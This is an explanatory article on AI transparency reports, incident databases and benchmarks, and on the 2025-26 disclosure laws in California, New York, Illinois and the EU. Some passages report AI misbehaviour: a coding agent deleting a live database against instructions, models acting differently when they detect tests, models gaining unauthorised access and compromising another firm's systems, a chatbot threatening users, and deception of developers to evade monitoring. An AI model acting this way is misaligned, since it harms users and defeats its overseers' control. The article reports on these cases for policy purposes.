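# Transparency reporting by AI developers as a source of technical standards and benchmarks

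## What do AI developers report about their systems, and what are standards and benchmarks?

AI developers are the companies and laboratories that train AI models and offer them for use. They know much more than outsiders about how those models behave, since they hold the training data, run their own tests and can see the logs. They share some of this knowledge in transparency reports, which are documents in which a developer states how it built, tested, restricted or used an AI system, or how the system failed. Some developers publish these reports voluntarily, and a growing number do so because the law requires it.

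A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how to build, test, manage or report something. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. A transparency report covers one developer's systems, whereas a whole industry can use the same standard or benchmark. Many people who work on AI policy expect that enough of these reports will eventually lead to standards and benchmarks.

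The phrase "transparency report" also has narrower meanings. Social media companies use it for a regular tally of takedowns and government requests. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, archived online in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses it for a document published with a new model. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to shape, uses it for a company's account of its risk management in general.

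### Four kinds of transparency report

A system card is a document that a developer publishes when it releases a particular model. A typical example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5, which describes the tests the company ran before release and compares the model with earlier ones. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and found no new causes for concern in its behavior. "Model card" is the older name. Strictly, a model card covers only the trained model, while a system card also covers the components around it, such as filters and a chat window. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, treats the two labels as largely interchangeable in practice. System cards began as a voluntary custom, but in California a developer can now use one to meet its legal duty to publish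 certain facts at release.

A frontier AI framework is a developer's public document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its strongest models, known as frontier models. It stays in force from one model to the next. It usually centers on what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security and restrict access. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* (2026) dates the first version of the company's framework to September 2023. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. The readers are mostly regulators, researchers and other developers. These frameworks also began as voluntary documents, but California now requires large developers to publish them. They differ considerably, and their risk levels do not correspond. OpenAI's has two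 tiers of danger, "high" and "critical", while the chipmaker NVIDIA gives each model a risk score from one to five.

Incident reports cover failures, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to settle what counts as an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human or other legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The paper uses the term "hazard" for cases where harm could plausibly have followed but did not, and it includes near misses in this category. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, or that fell short of the harm named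 in a reporting rule.

If a chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, it is an incident if the patient takes the dose and falls ill, and a near miss if a pharmacist catches the mistake. The chatbot's fault is the same in both cases, so a reporting rule that covers only actual harm misses cases that people could learn from.

Developers, users and bystanders all write incident reports, which often go to an authority rather than the public. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, that takes confidential reports, which are mandatory for developers and voluntary for the public. Other collections are open and voluntary, and the best known is the AI Incident Database. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) found that it held more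 than 2,000 reports of harm, but that neither it nor similar databases tracked near misses.

Periodic reports on use and enforcement count what happened on a developer's service over some months. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. In the same six months it sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases. Anthropic publishes most of these figures voluntarily, but the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires a report for some features of its chatbot. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) comes with templates that an EU regulation prescribes.

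### What a technical standard fixes

A standard is by definition agreed on, so a company's private rule for testing its own models, however good, becomes a standard only when a wider group adopts it.

Standards differ in what they specify. A product standard specifies properties of the product, such as the shape of a plug or the amount of lead in a toy. A testing standard specifies a procedure, such as how fast a car hits the barrier and what sort of dummy sits in the seat. It need not set a passing result. A management-system standard covers how an organisation works, including who approves a risk, what records staff keep and how often someone reviews them. A firm can follow such a standard fully and still make a poor product. A reporting standard specifies what a report must contain and how the writer must state the results.

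Reporting standards are the type of standard most similar to transparency reports, and older fields have long had them. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) points to the electronics industry's datasheets, which give a component's performance under different test conditions, and to TRIPOD, a medical guideline for reporting prediction models. Machine learning at that time had neither standard stress tests nor a standard format for the results, but it now has some formats. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 20 developers have answered a common set of questions about their risk management under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, for which the OECD runs a reporting framework.

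Common headings can reveal facts that a firm's own choice of headings would leave hidden. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the first round of reports under the Digital Services Act, in which platforms had to break down their moderation staff by language. X, formerly Twitter, reported more than 2,000 moderators with English as a primary language and at most two each for Dutch, Italian, Polish and several other languages.

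### A score and a record of failures

A benchmark needs both a set of questions and a scoring rule that covers the test conditions, which developers have not always kept equal. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, was commonly used for years to evaluate language models. Bommasani and colleagues describe how Google compared the MMLU score of its Gemini model with that of OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini had received 32 worked examples and reasoned step by step, while GPT-4 had received five examples without step-by-step reasoning. Even the software that runs the test can change which model scores higher. A benchmark is not necessarily a standard, since a research group can publish one that developers are free to ignore.

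A benchmark score and a record of failures in use are different kinds of evidence. Suppose the chatbot's developer tests it on 1,000 questions about doses and it answers 990 correctly. Its score is 99 per cent, which can be compared with a rival chatbot's score on the same questions. Over the following month, 40 users complain of a wrong dose. Nobody can tell whether that is better or worse than the test suggested without knowing the exposure, meaning the amount of use behind the count. If users asked 4,000 questions about doses, 40 errors agree with the test. If they asked four million, the complaints come to one in 100,000, but the error rate may be higher because users who never noticed a wrong answer did not complain. But if 30 of the 40 had typed a child's weight in pounds where the chatbot assumed kilograms, the complaints would also show the developer a fault that nobody had thought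 to test for.

Real figures have the same gaps. Readers can calculate from Anthropic's numbers that about one in ten appeals succeeded, but not how common misuse is. The number of bans rises when detection improves as well as when more people break the rules, and Anthropic does not report the total number of accounts alongside it. Bommasani and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from social media companies, which check a random sample of posts by hand to estimate how many violations their filters missed.

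Test scores also have weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and then behave differently, and that many benchmarks no longer separate good models from better ones because nearly all score close to the maximum. Known failures can also weigh against good test results. In the system card for the later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests came to light.

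### How the practice grew

Compulsory disclosure is much older than AI. In 1933 and 1934, after the crash of 1929, the US Congress required companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their finances. Bernard (2024) observes in *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models* that financial reporting rules have generally followed scandals in this way. By the time the rules were introduced, it was much clearer what the reports needed to contain.

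Technology companies began publishing transparency reports voluntarily. In 2010 Google reported that it had received more than 1,200 government requests from 36 jurisdictions to remove content or hand over information. Other companies followed, especially after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about surveillance. According to a count that Bommasani and colleagues cite, six companies issued such reports in 2012, more than 60 in 2015 and 88 by 2021.

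Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented the idea of model cards at a conference in January 2019. They had noticed that biases in commercial systems, including face recognition, came to light only after the systems were in use and the people they failed had spoken up. They proposed a card of one or two pages that would give a model's intended uses, the data used to test it, and results broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type, so that a buyer could see a weakness before using the model.

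In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues proposed regular reports on foundation models, the broadly trained models that developers adapt to many tasks. They had found the social media reports easy to locate and clearly laid out. But each company chose what to include, the figures were hard to compare, and readers often could not see how a company had arrived at them. Under their proposal, every developer would answer the same 100 questions, taken from an existing transparency index. They wanted developers to start reporting while the industry was young, without waiting for a scandal.

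Legal duties soon followed. California's governor signed the state's law on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, gives both dates. The EU published a code of practice in 2025 to help developers meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models.

### From disclosure to standards: the claim

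Supporters of this reporting often argue that it not only informs the public but also provides the evidence and pressure that lead people to create standards and benchmarks. Kolt and colleagues argue that officials who know what models can do and how they fail can write standards that keep up with the technology. For example, a report of a new biological capability might lead government specialists to propose a further test. Kolt and colleagues also argue that scrutiny would push less careful developers to spend more on safety and copy the best practices of others.

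Something similar happened in car safety, where a record of failures showed what the test had left out. Mitchell and colleagues recall that crash testers introduced dummies with female proportions only after researchers found that women suffered serious head injuries more often than men in real side impacts.

The claim that transparency reporting leads to technical standards is still largely a forecast for AI, and developers have helped make it. Kolt and two co-authors worked at Google DeepMind. *Building trust in AI*, an article on the OECD's website that draws on Anthropic's experience, cites reports on government data requests as a precedent. Publishing these reports began as a voluntary step and became standard practice in the industry, but this does not show that reporting produces technical standards. More than a decade after Google's first report, Bommasani and colleagues still found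 that platforms measured things in their own ways and that readers could not compare the results.

The process can fail at three points. The first is at the start, because firms may not report at all or may stop reporting. Bommasani and colleagues describe a steep decline in new voluntary reporting by the major platforms since 2021, and X had stopped updating its transparency pages.

Developers that report on their systems may report falsely, or they may disclose selectively, publishing favourable results and leaving out the rest. Social media companies have seldom given outsiders enough access to check their figures. Bengio and colleagues find that there is still only limited outside assessment of whether developers keep the commitments in their frontier AI frameworks.

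Someone also has to turn the reports into rules. Kolt and colleagues think that a government body needs technical skill, secure systems, legal authority and independence before it can use the reports it receives, and they call this a new "muscle" that governments have yet to develop. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, lists what happens after a report comes in as one of seven design choices. Others include who files reports and whether they may stay anonymous. California has left much of this open. Its bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the yearly summaries due from 2027 will be anonymous and aggregated, so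 a standards committee outside government may have little more than those summaries to work from.

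## How can a disclosure become a standard or a benchmark?

Transparency reports can become standards, benchmarks or rules in four main ways. Researchers can sort reported failures into types and write tests for each type. Legislators or standards bodies can compare the practices that developers describe and adopt the common ones. Readers who cannot compare reports can press for a shared format, and regulators can use reported evidence to decide where to set a legal threshold.

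### From failure reports to a benchmark

Researchers first collect reports and merge those that describe the same event. They label what went wrong in each case and group the labels into categories. Then they write test cases for each category and set a rule for scoring the results.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) is an example of the sorting stage. It covers 150 failures in systems that combine a language model with other components, such as a search tool. The reports came from the public records of 12 open-source projects (97 cases) and from unnamed companies (53). The researchers grouped the failures into 23 modes according to where in the system each failure began. In one mode (8 per cent of cases), the model invented facts when it had to work from cluttered material. This category is specific enough for a tester to turn into a test, by giving the system a question along with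 irrelevant documents and checking the answer for invented facts.

Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned incident reports into a scored test in *RealHarm*. They reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 harmful conversations with chatbots, which they sorted into ten kinds of hazard. False or invented information was the most common. They then wrote a corrected, harmless version of each conversation and ran both sets through ten moderation systems, which companies use to filter out bad output. They counted how many harmful conversations each system flagged and how many harmless ones it flagged by mistake, and found a significant gap in protection. *RealHarm* is a benchmark because it has fixed examples and a scoring rule, although its purpose was to find out how many incidents the filters would have prevented, not to rank the filters.

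Fewer than one in ten of the incidents ended up in the test, partly because Le Jeune and colleagues needed the actual words of the conversation. Few reports are that detailed. The AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but most contained only basic data and no labels from a taxonomy. New laws may not solve this problem. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Without the logs and a known cause, a tester may be unable to reproduce a reported failure.

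Detailed reports can expose gaps in existing tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 602 candidate reports about AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools, and merged duplicates to leave 487 records. The paper compared these with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. InjecAgent covered only three of the registry's twelve types of attack surface, meaning the places where an agent is vulnerable. All its cases began with an attacker, whereas the registry contained 92 failures with no attacker. An agent could therefore pass every InjecAgent test and still fail as a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly did in July 2025, when it deleted a live database after users had repeatedly told it to change nothing.

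Many safety benchmarks are based on documents rather than recorded failures. Le Jeune and colleagues cite AIR-Bench, whose makers drew 314 risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. That method can cover dangers that have not yet occurred, which a collection of incidents cannot. Incident collections also overrepresent incidents that reach the press. Almost 90 per cent of the incidents in *RealHarm* mainly damaged a company's reputation, and Le Jeune and colleagues think its reliance on public reports helps to explain this. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) describes earlier taxonomies built from 321 privacy incidents and 283 system failures, and lists reporting bias among the method's main limits. A benchmark built from incidents can show whether a system repeats known mistakes, but its mix of cases does not show how common each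 mistake is.

### From common practice to a rule

Developers also disclose what they do to prevent failures. If several publish their methods, an outsider can compare the methods, pick out what most of the developers do and call it best practice. A legislature or standards body can then require it.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card. The company noted that the proposed framework resembled its own and those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It argued that a law would standardise these practices "without setting them in stone" and stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures later. California adopted a similar requirement in September 2025.

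Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that each company chooses the standards and methods in its framework and must then follow them. The law made the common practice of publishing a framework mandatory. To develop a technical standard from these frameworks, someone still has to compare their contents and decide which methods work.

Turning a disclosed practice into a standard requires descriptions detailed enough to compare, and evidence that the practice works, beyond the fact that many developers use it. If every developer runs the same weak test, a law that adopts it will only make that test compulsory. Companies also benefit when their existing practices become the rule, because they have already paid for them.

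To get better descriptions, Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that share information on risks and safeguards should receive it from others. Commercially sensitive details, such as how a company trained its model, would go only to government.

Courts could also help turn disclosures into standards. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, propose that judges should be able to compare a defendant's safety documents with those of similar developers. A company that skipped a test all its rivals ran would then have to explain why, even if no standards body had written the test down.

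### From mismatched reports to a common format

When many organisations report the same kind of information in different ways, readers cannot compare their reports and companies may have to file the same facts several times. Both groups then have a reason to want a reporting standard.

Kumar and colleagues compared several collections of AI incidents and found that they count different things. The AI Incident Database groups public reports into incidents, the OECD's monitor also includes hazards, and AIAAIC includes controversies. AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", so it does not count a failure that a developer finds and fixes privately. Because of these differences, comparing one collection's total with another's can't show whether AI is getting safer.

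Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that designers of an incident reporting system have to decide, among other things, what reports should contain and how to format them. They expect shared forms to help regulators see patterns and reduce companies' work. They also warn that several separate systems could cause reporting fatigue.

Demand for a common format does not guarantee one. For social media reports, the EU's templates came only with a law. A company with poor results may prefer a format that makes its results hard to compare with others'. Governments can also require reports without setting a format. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told developers to give the government information about their most powerful models, but Kolt and colleagues note that it did not prescribe the exact form. The Department of Commerce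 proposed a reporting policy in response to the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Casper and colleagues thought this might stall the policy permanently.

### From reported evidence to a threshold

A threshold is a rule that places extra duties on whoever exceeds a fixed value of a measured quantity. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

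Kolt and colleagues expect disclosures to help change computing thresholds. After investigating a newly reported capability, officials could recommend a different threshold.

Deciding what to measure may be harder. In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues consider measuring the size of the company, the cost of building the model, the model's test results, or its effect on the public, such as its number of users. They compare how early each figure is available, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate computing power before training begins, but it is a poor guide to how people will use the model. Test results are closer to the actual risk but are available only after training, and the number of users is known later still.

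Thresholds based on test results also depend on an agreed test. US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and any competent laboratory can check a toy. There is no equally settled way to measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon, so a regulator who wants to use reported evidence may need a benchmark first. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the risk levels in companies' own frameworks could be a starting point for agreement, with outside auditors to keep the measurements consistent.

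Someone must also have the authority to change the threshold and a reason to review it. California's legislature has widened its data breach law several times as evidence of new threats emerged. The state's AI law calls for a yearly report, starting in 2027, on whether to update its thresholds. However, Singer and Phillips-Robins warn that the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident may leave governments with less information for dealing with future harms. If officials hear only about the worst events, they will have little evidence on whether smaller models below the threshold are causing harm.

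### What a failure count needs to include

Regulators, researchers and buyers may want to compare failure counts, but the counts can mislead. Suppose two companies each sell an AI agent that processes insurance claims. System A's developer reports 40 failures in 10 million tasks, and System B's developer reports 3 in 1 million. System A looks worse by both count and rate, with 4 reported failures per million tasks compared with 3 for System B.

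But developers can report only the failures they notice. Suppose A's developer catches and reports 80 per cent of its failures, and B's developer 20 per cent. A's 40 reports then correspond to 50 failures (40 ÷ 0.8), and B's 3 reports to 15 (3 ÷ 0.2).

| | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported failures | 40 | 3 |
| Tasks | 10 million | 1 million |
| Reported failures per million tasks | 4 | 3 |
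| Share of failures caught and reported | 80% | 20% |
| Estimated failures | 50 | 15 |
| Estimated failures per million tasks | 5 | 15 |

B now appears to fail three times as often as A. The estimated failure rate is the number of reported failures per task, divided by the share of failures the developer detects. If A's share stays at 80 per cent, B is the better system only if its developer detects more than 60 per cent of failures. At 60 per cent the two systems tie, because 3 ÷ 0.6 equals A's estimated rate of 5.

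A usable report therefore has to include exposure (here, the number of tasks) as well as the rate, because a small exposure makes the rate uncertain. If failures happen independently and at a steady rate, B's 3 reports in a million tasks are consistent with a long-run reporting rate of about 0.6 to 8.8 per million, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A's 40 reports give a much narrower range, about 2.9 to 5.4. After correction for detection, the ranges are roughly 3 to 44 for B and 3.6 to 6.8 for A. B is probably worse, but the ranges overlap.

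The companies also have to define "failure" the same way. Suppose A's developer counts every wrong payment, including 30 that a clerk stopped in time, while B's developer counts only wrong payments that went out. Under B's definition, A would have 10 failures instead of 40, and its reported rate would fall from 4 per million to 1.

Finally, the report needs an estimate of the share of failures that the developer detects. Staff can check tasks at random, but if only 15 in a million go wrong, they would have to check about 67,000 to expect to find one. Planting known failures may take less work. If staff put 100 faulty claims into the records and the company's monitoring flags 20, it catches about 20 per cent of real failures, provided that the planted ones are about as hard to spot.

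Detection differs between real companies too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security test without adequate safeguards, and its models compromised the systems of another AI company. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Before that search, a table of reported incidents would have omitted these and made those firms' records look better than they were.

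Kumar and colleagues decline to calculate failure rates from their registry because they do not know how many agents were in use. In their main group of records, 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous systems involved actual harm, compared with 8 per cent of those about assistants. The records on autonomous systems included far more failures in real use, while many others described weaknesses that researchers had demonstrated without hurting anyone, so the gap does not prove that autonomy is dangerous. The website that supplied the most records contributed 75 to the main group, none involving actual harm. Excluding them raises the group's overall share of harmful cases from 24 to 31 per cent.

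If regulators published raw counts of failures, the developer that searched hardest for them could look the worst. Kolt and colleagues also fear that a duty to disclose test results may deter some companies from testing rigorously. They suggest safe harbours, legal promises to spare companies some penalties if they report promptly and honestly.

### The case for gathering evidence first

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have placed broader duties on AI developers, and asked three scholars to help the state find another approach. In the resulting California Report, published in June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues start from what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may make rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent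 the harm.

Bommasani and colleagues propose starting with rules that produce evidence. Developers would publish information about their data, safety practices, security, testing and the effects of their models. Outside researchers would have legal protection for testing those models. Developers would have to report certain harmful events, and users could report them voluntarily. The proposal recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms, to keep the reports consistent, and reviewing the definition as reports come in. Governments could then use this evidence to decide whether they needed stricter rules.

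The report counts simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system fail and comparisons with other industries as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. Bommasani and colleagues write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage.

Bommasani and colleagues use comparisons with the tobacco and oil industries to explain why disclosure needs outside checks. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while publicly stressing uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, but the company described such projections as speculative. In both cases the firms had useful evidence that the public lacked. The report therefore recommends a policy of "trust but verify", in which governments draw on developers' knowledge but have independent people check it. Bommasani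 and colleagues say they do not mean that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies already disclose much more voluntarily.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI drew on the California Report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting such laws into practice from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, says the law can ease the evidence dilemma by producing information for later policy. The guide is not an independent test of the idea, because its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report. It adds that some dangers that were hypothetical at the time of that report have since been documented, as models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases without permission.

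They also write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They argue that California still has to improve its capacity to evaluate AI systems and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of them, Michael Chen, has since joined the state office that receives reports of such incidents, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic.

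### The dispute over waiting

Critics of evidence-based policy worry that it causes delay. Casper and colleagues argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect dangers that are new or hard to measure. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes helped persuade engineers to discount warnings. A good record is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. Casper and colleagues also describe how industries have called for more research to hold off regulation on issues including tobacco, acid rain and the ozone layer.

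Another worry is that companies can choose which evidence exists. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and organisational decisions behind them, so other developers could not learn from them. Companies also pay for much of the research on AI. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy for not listing business ties held by five of its 17 authors. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, also co-led the California Report. The article was later updated with a general note that several authors had other affiliations, without naming them.

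This objection is strong against a policy of doing nothing until evidence appears, but weaker against the California approach. Casper and colleagues themselves supply much of the reply by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Knowing too little about an ingredient can justify postponing a ban, but it is also a reason to require the label sooner.

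Casper and colleagues also list 15 goals for process regulation, including registration of powerful models, risk assessments by independent examiners, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. These would make it harder for companies to choose the evidence, because the law would set what they had to document and outsiders could examine it. Some object that this would burden developers, but Casper and colleagues answer that the leading ones have already promised to do some of the most demanding items. Others fear that disclosure would lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that evidence is meant to inform policy, and that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers.

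Both sides therefore support compulsory disclosure but disagree about how soon binding technical rules should follow. Anthropic argues that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods for testing AI go out of date within months. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (September 2026) that voluntary commitments are a start but that real safety requires enforceable standards and independent oversight.

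The California Report takes no position on any particular bill and does not say how much evidence should trigger a limit on what developers may build. Without such a trigger, a government can keep collecting reports and postponing the decision. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968, after years of fact-finding and opposition from carmakers. Bommasani and colleagues think governments have only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

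## What must AI developers disclose by law, and what did the rules miss in 2026?

Three American states and the European Union now have laws requiring AI developers to disclose how they assess dangers from their models and to report some of their failures. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came first, and *Trust but Verify* credits it with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it was not specific enough. In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law (*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to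 hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act, but Meta refused to.

The table below is based on the legal texts: AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the EU's Act and Code. The Illinois penalties come from another law firm's briefing, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

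| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
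| Public | Frontier AI framework; a transparency report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the yearly audit | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of the safety framework and model reports where needed to manage risk |
| For an authority only | Incident reports; summaries of risk assessments of internal use | Same | Same | Technical documentation on request; under the Code, full framework, model reports and incident reports |
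| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
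| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

The state laws apply to few companies. A smaller developer that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish some basic facts about it and report incidents, but in California and New York the fines for breaking these rules apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Developers don't have to report incidents with a very capable model trained below the threshold, though California and Illinois encourage them to.

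The fines are also small for companies of this size. The EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in revenue up to $300 million, while California could fine it up to $1 million per violation.

None of the state laws prescribes a test, so large developers choose their own assessments of catastrophic risk. With each new model, a developer must summarise these assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets or details that could endanger security, but it must describe the type of information removed and keep the full version for five years. Only Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, to make developers' claims easier to verify. This is a small step towards a reporting standard, but two developers could still use the same format to report results from quite different tests.

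### What counts as an incident in California

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines as four kinds of event:

- **Misuse of weights.** Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
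- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** Loss of control over a frontier model causes death or injury.
- **Deception.** A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

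The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way.

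In California the 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. If the developer finds that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. In New York and Illinois the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. This gives the developer less room to wait until its own investigation ends before reporting.

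Incident reports can be very short. California's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a reportable incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law does not require the report to include the cause, the logs or the exposure.

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES, California's emergency office, must send the legislature and governor an anonymised yearly summary of incidents. New York's equivalent reports start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029, and both must also recommend any changes needed to the law. Because the laws cover so few companies, a report on one or two incidents might have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep the developer anonymous.

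Cal OES also receives confidential summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers send these every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the state. In New York and Illinois, the state agency must approve any different schedule. These summaries could give officials an early view of unreleased models, but the duty covers only assessments that the developer has made.

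Employees have a third route under SB 53, which protects staff who handle critical safety risks if they tell the state's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report before any incident occurs. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised yearly figures on these reports.

### What the EU adds

The AI Act defines a serious incident much more broadly than California does. Its definition covers events that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a chatbot's advice about a medicine led to one patient's death, its developer might have to report the death in the EU, but none of California's four categories would clearly apply.

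Under the Code, once a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The Code also calls for details that could help someone write a test. A full report describes the chain of events, the model's outputs, the root cause, any safeguards that failed, and any possibly related patterns the developer has noticed, such as data on near misses. But the reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and the public does not see them. A standards committee would depend on the Office to share what it had learned.

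The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which include systems for hiring or for deciding who gets credit. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents too, so in practice the postponement delays a large source of evidence about failures in everyday use.

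### Where the laws refer to standards

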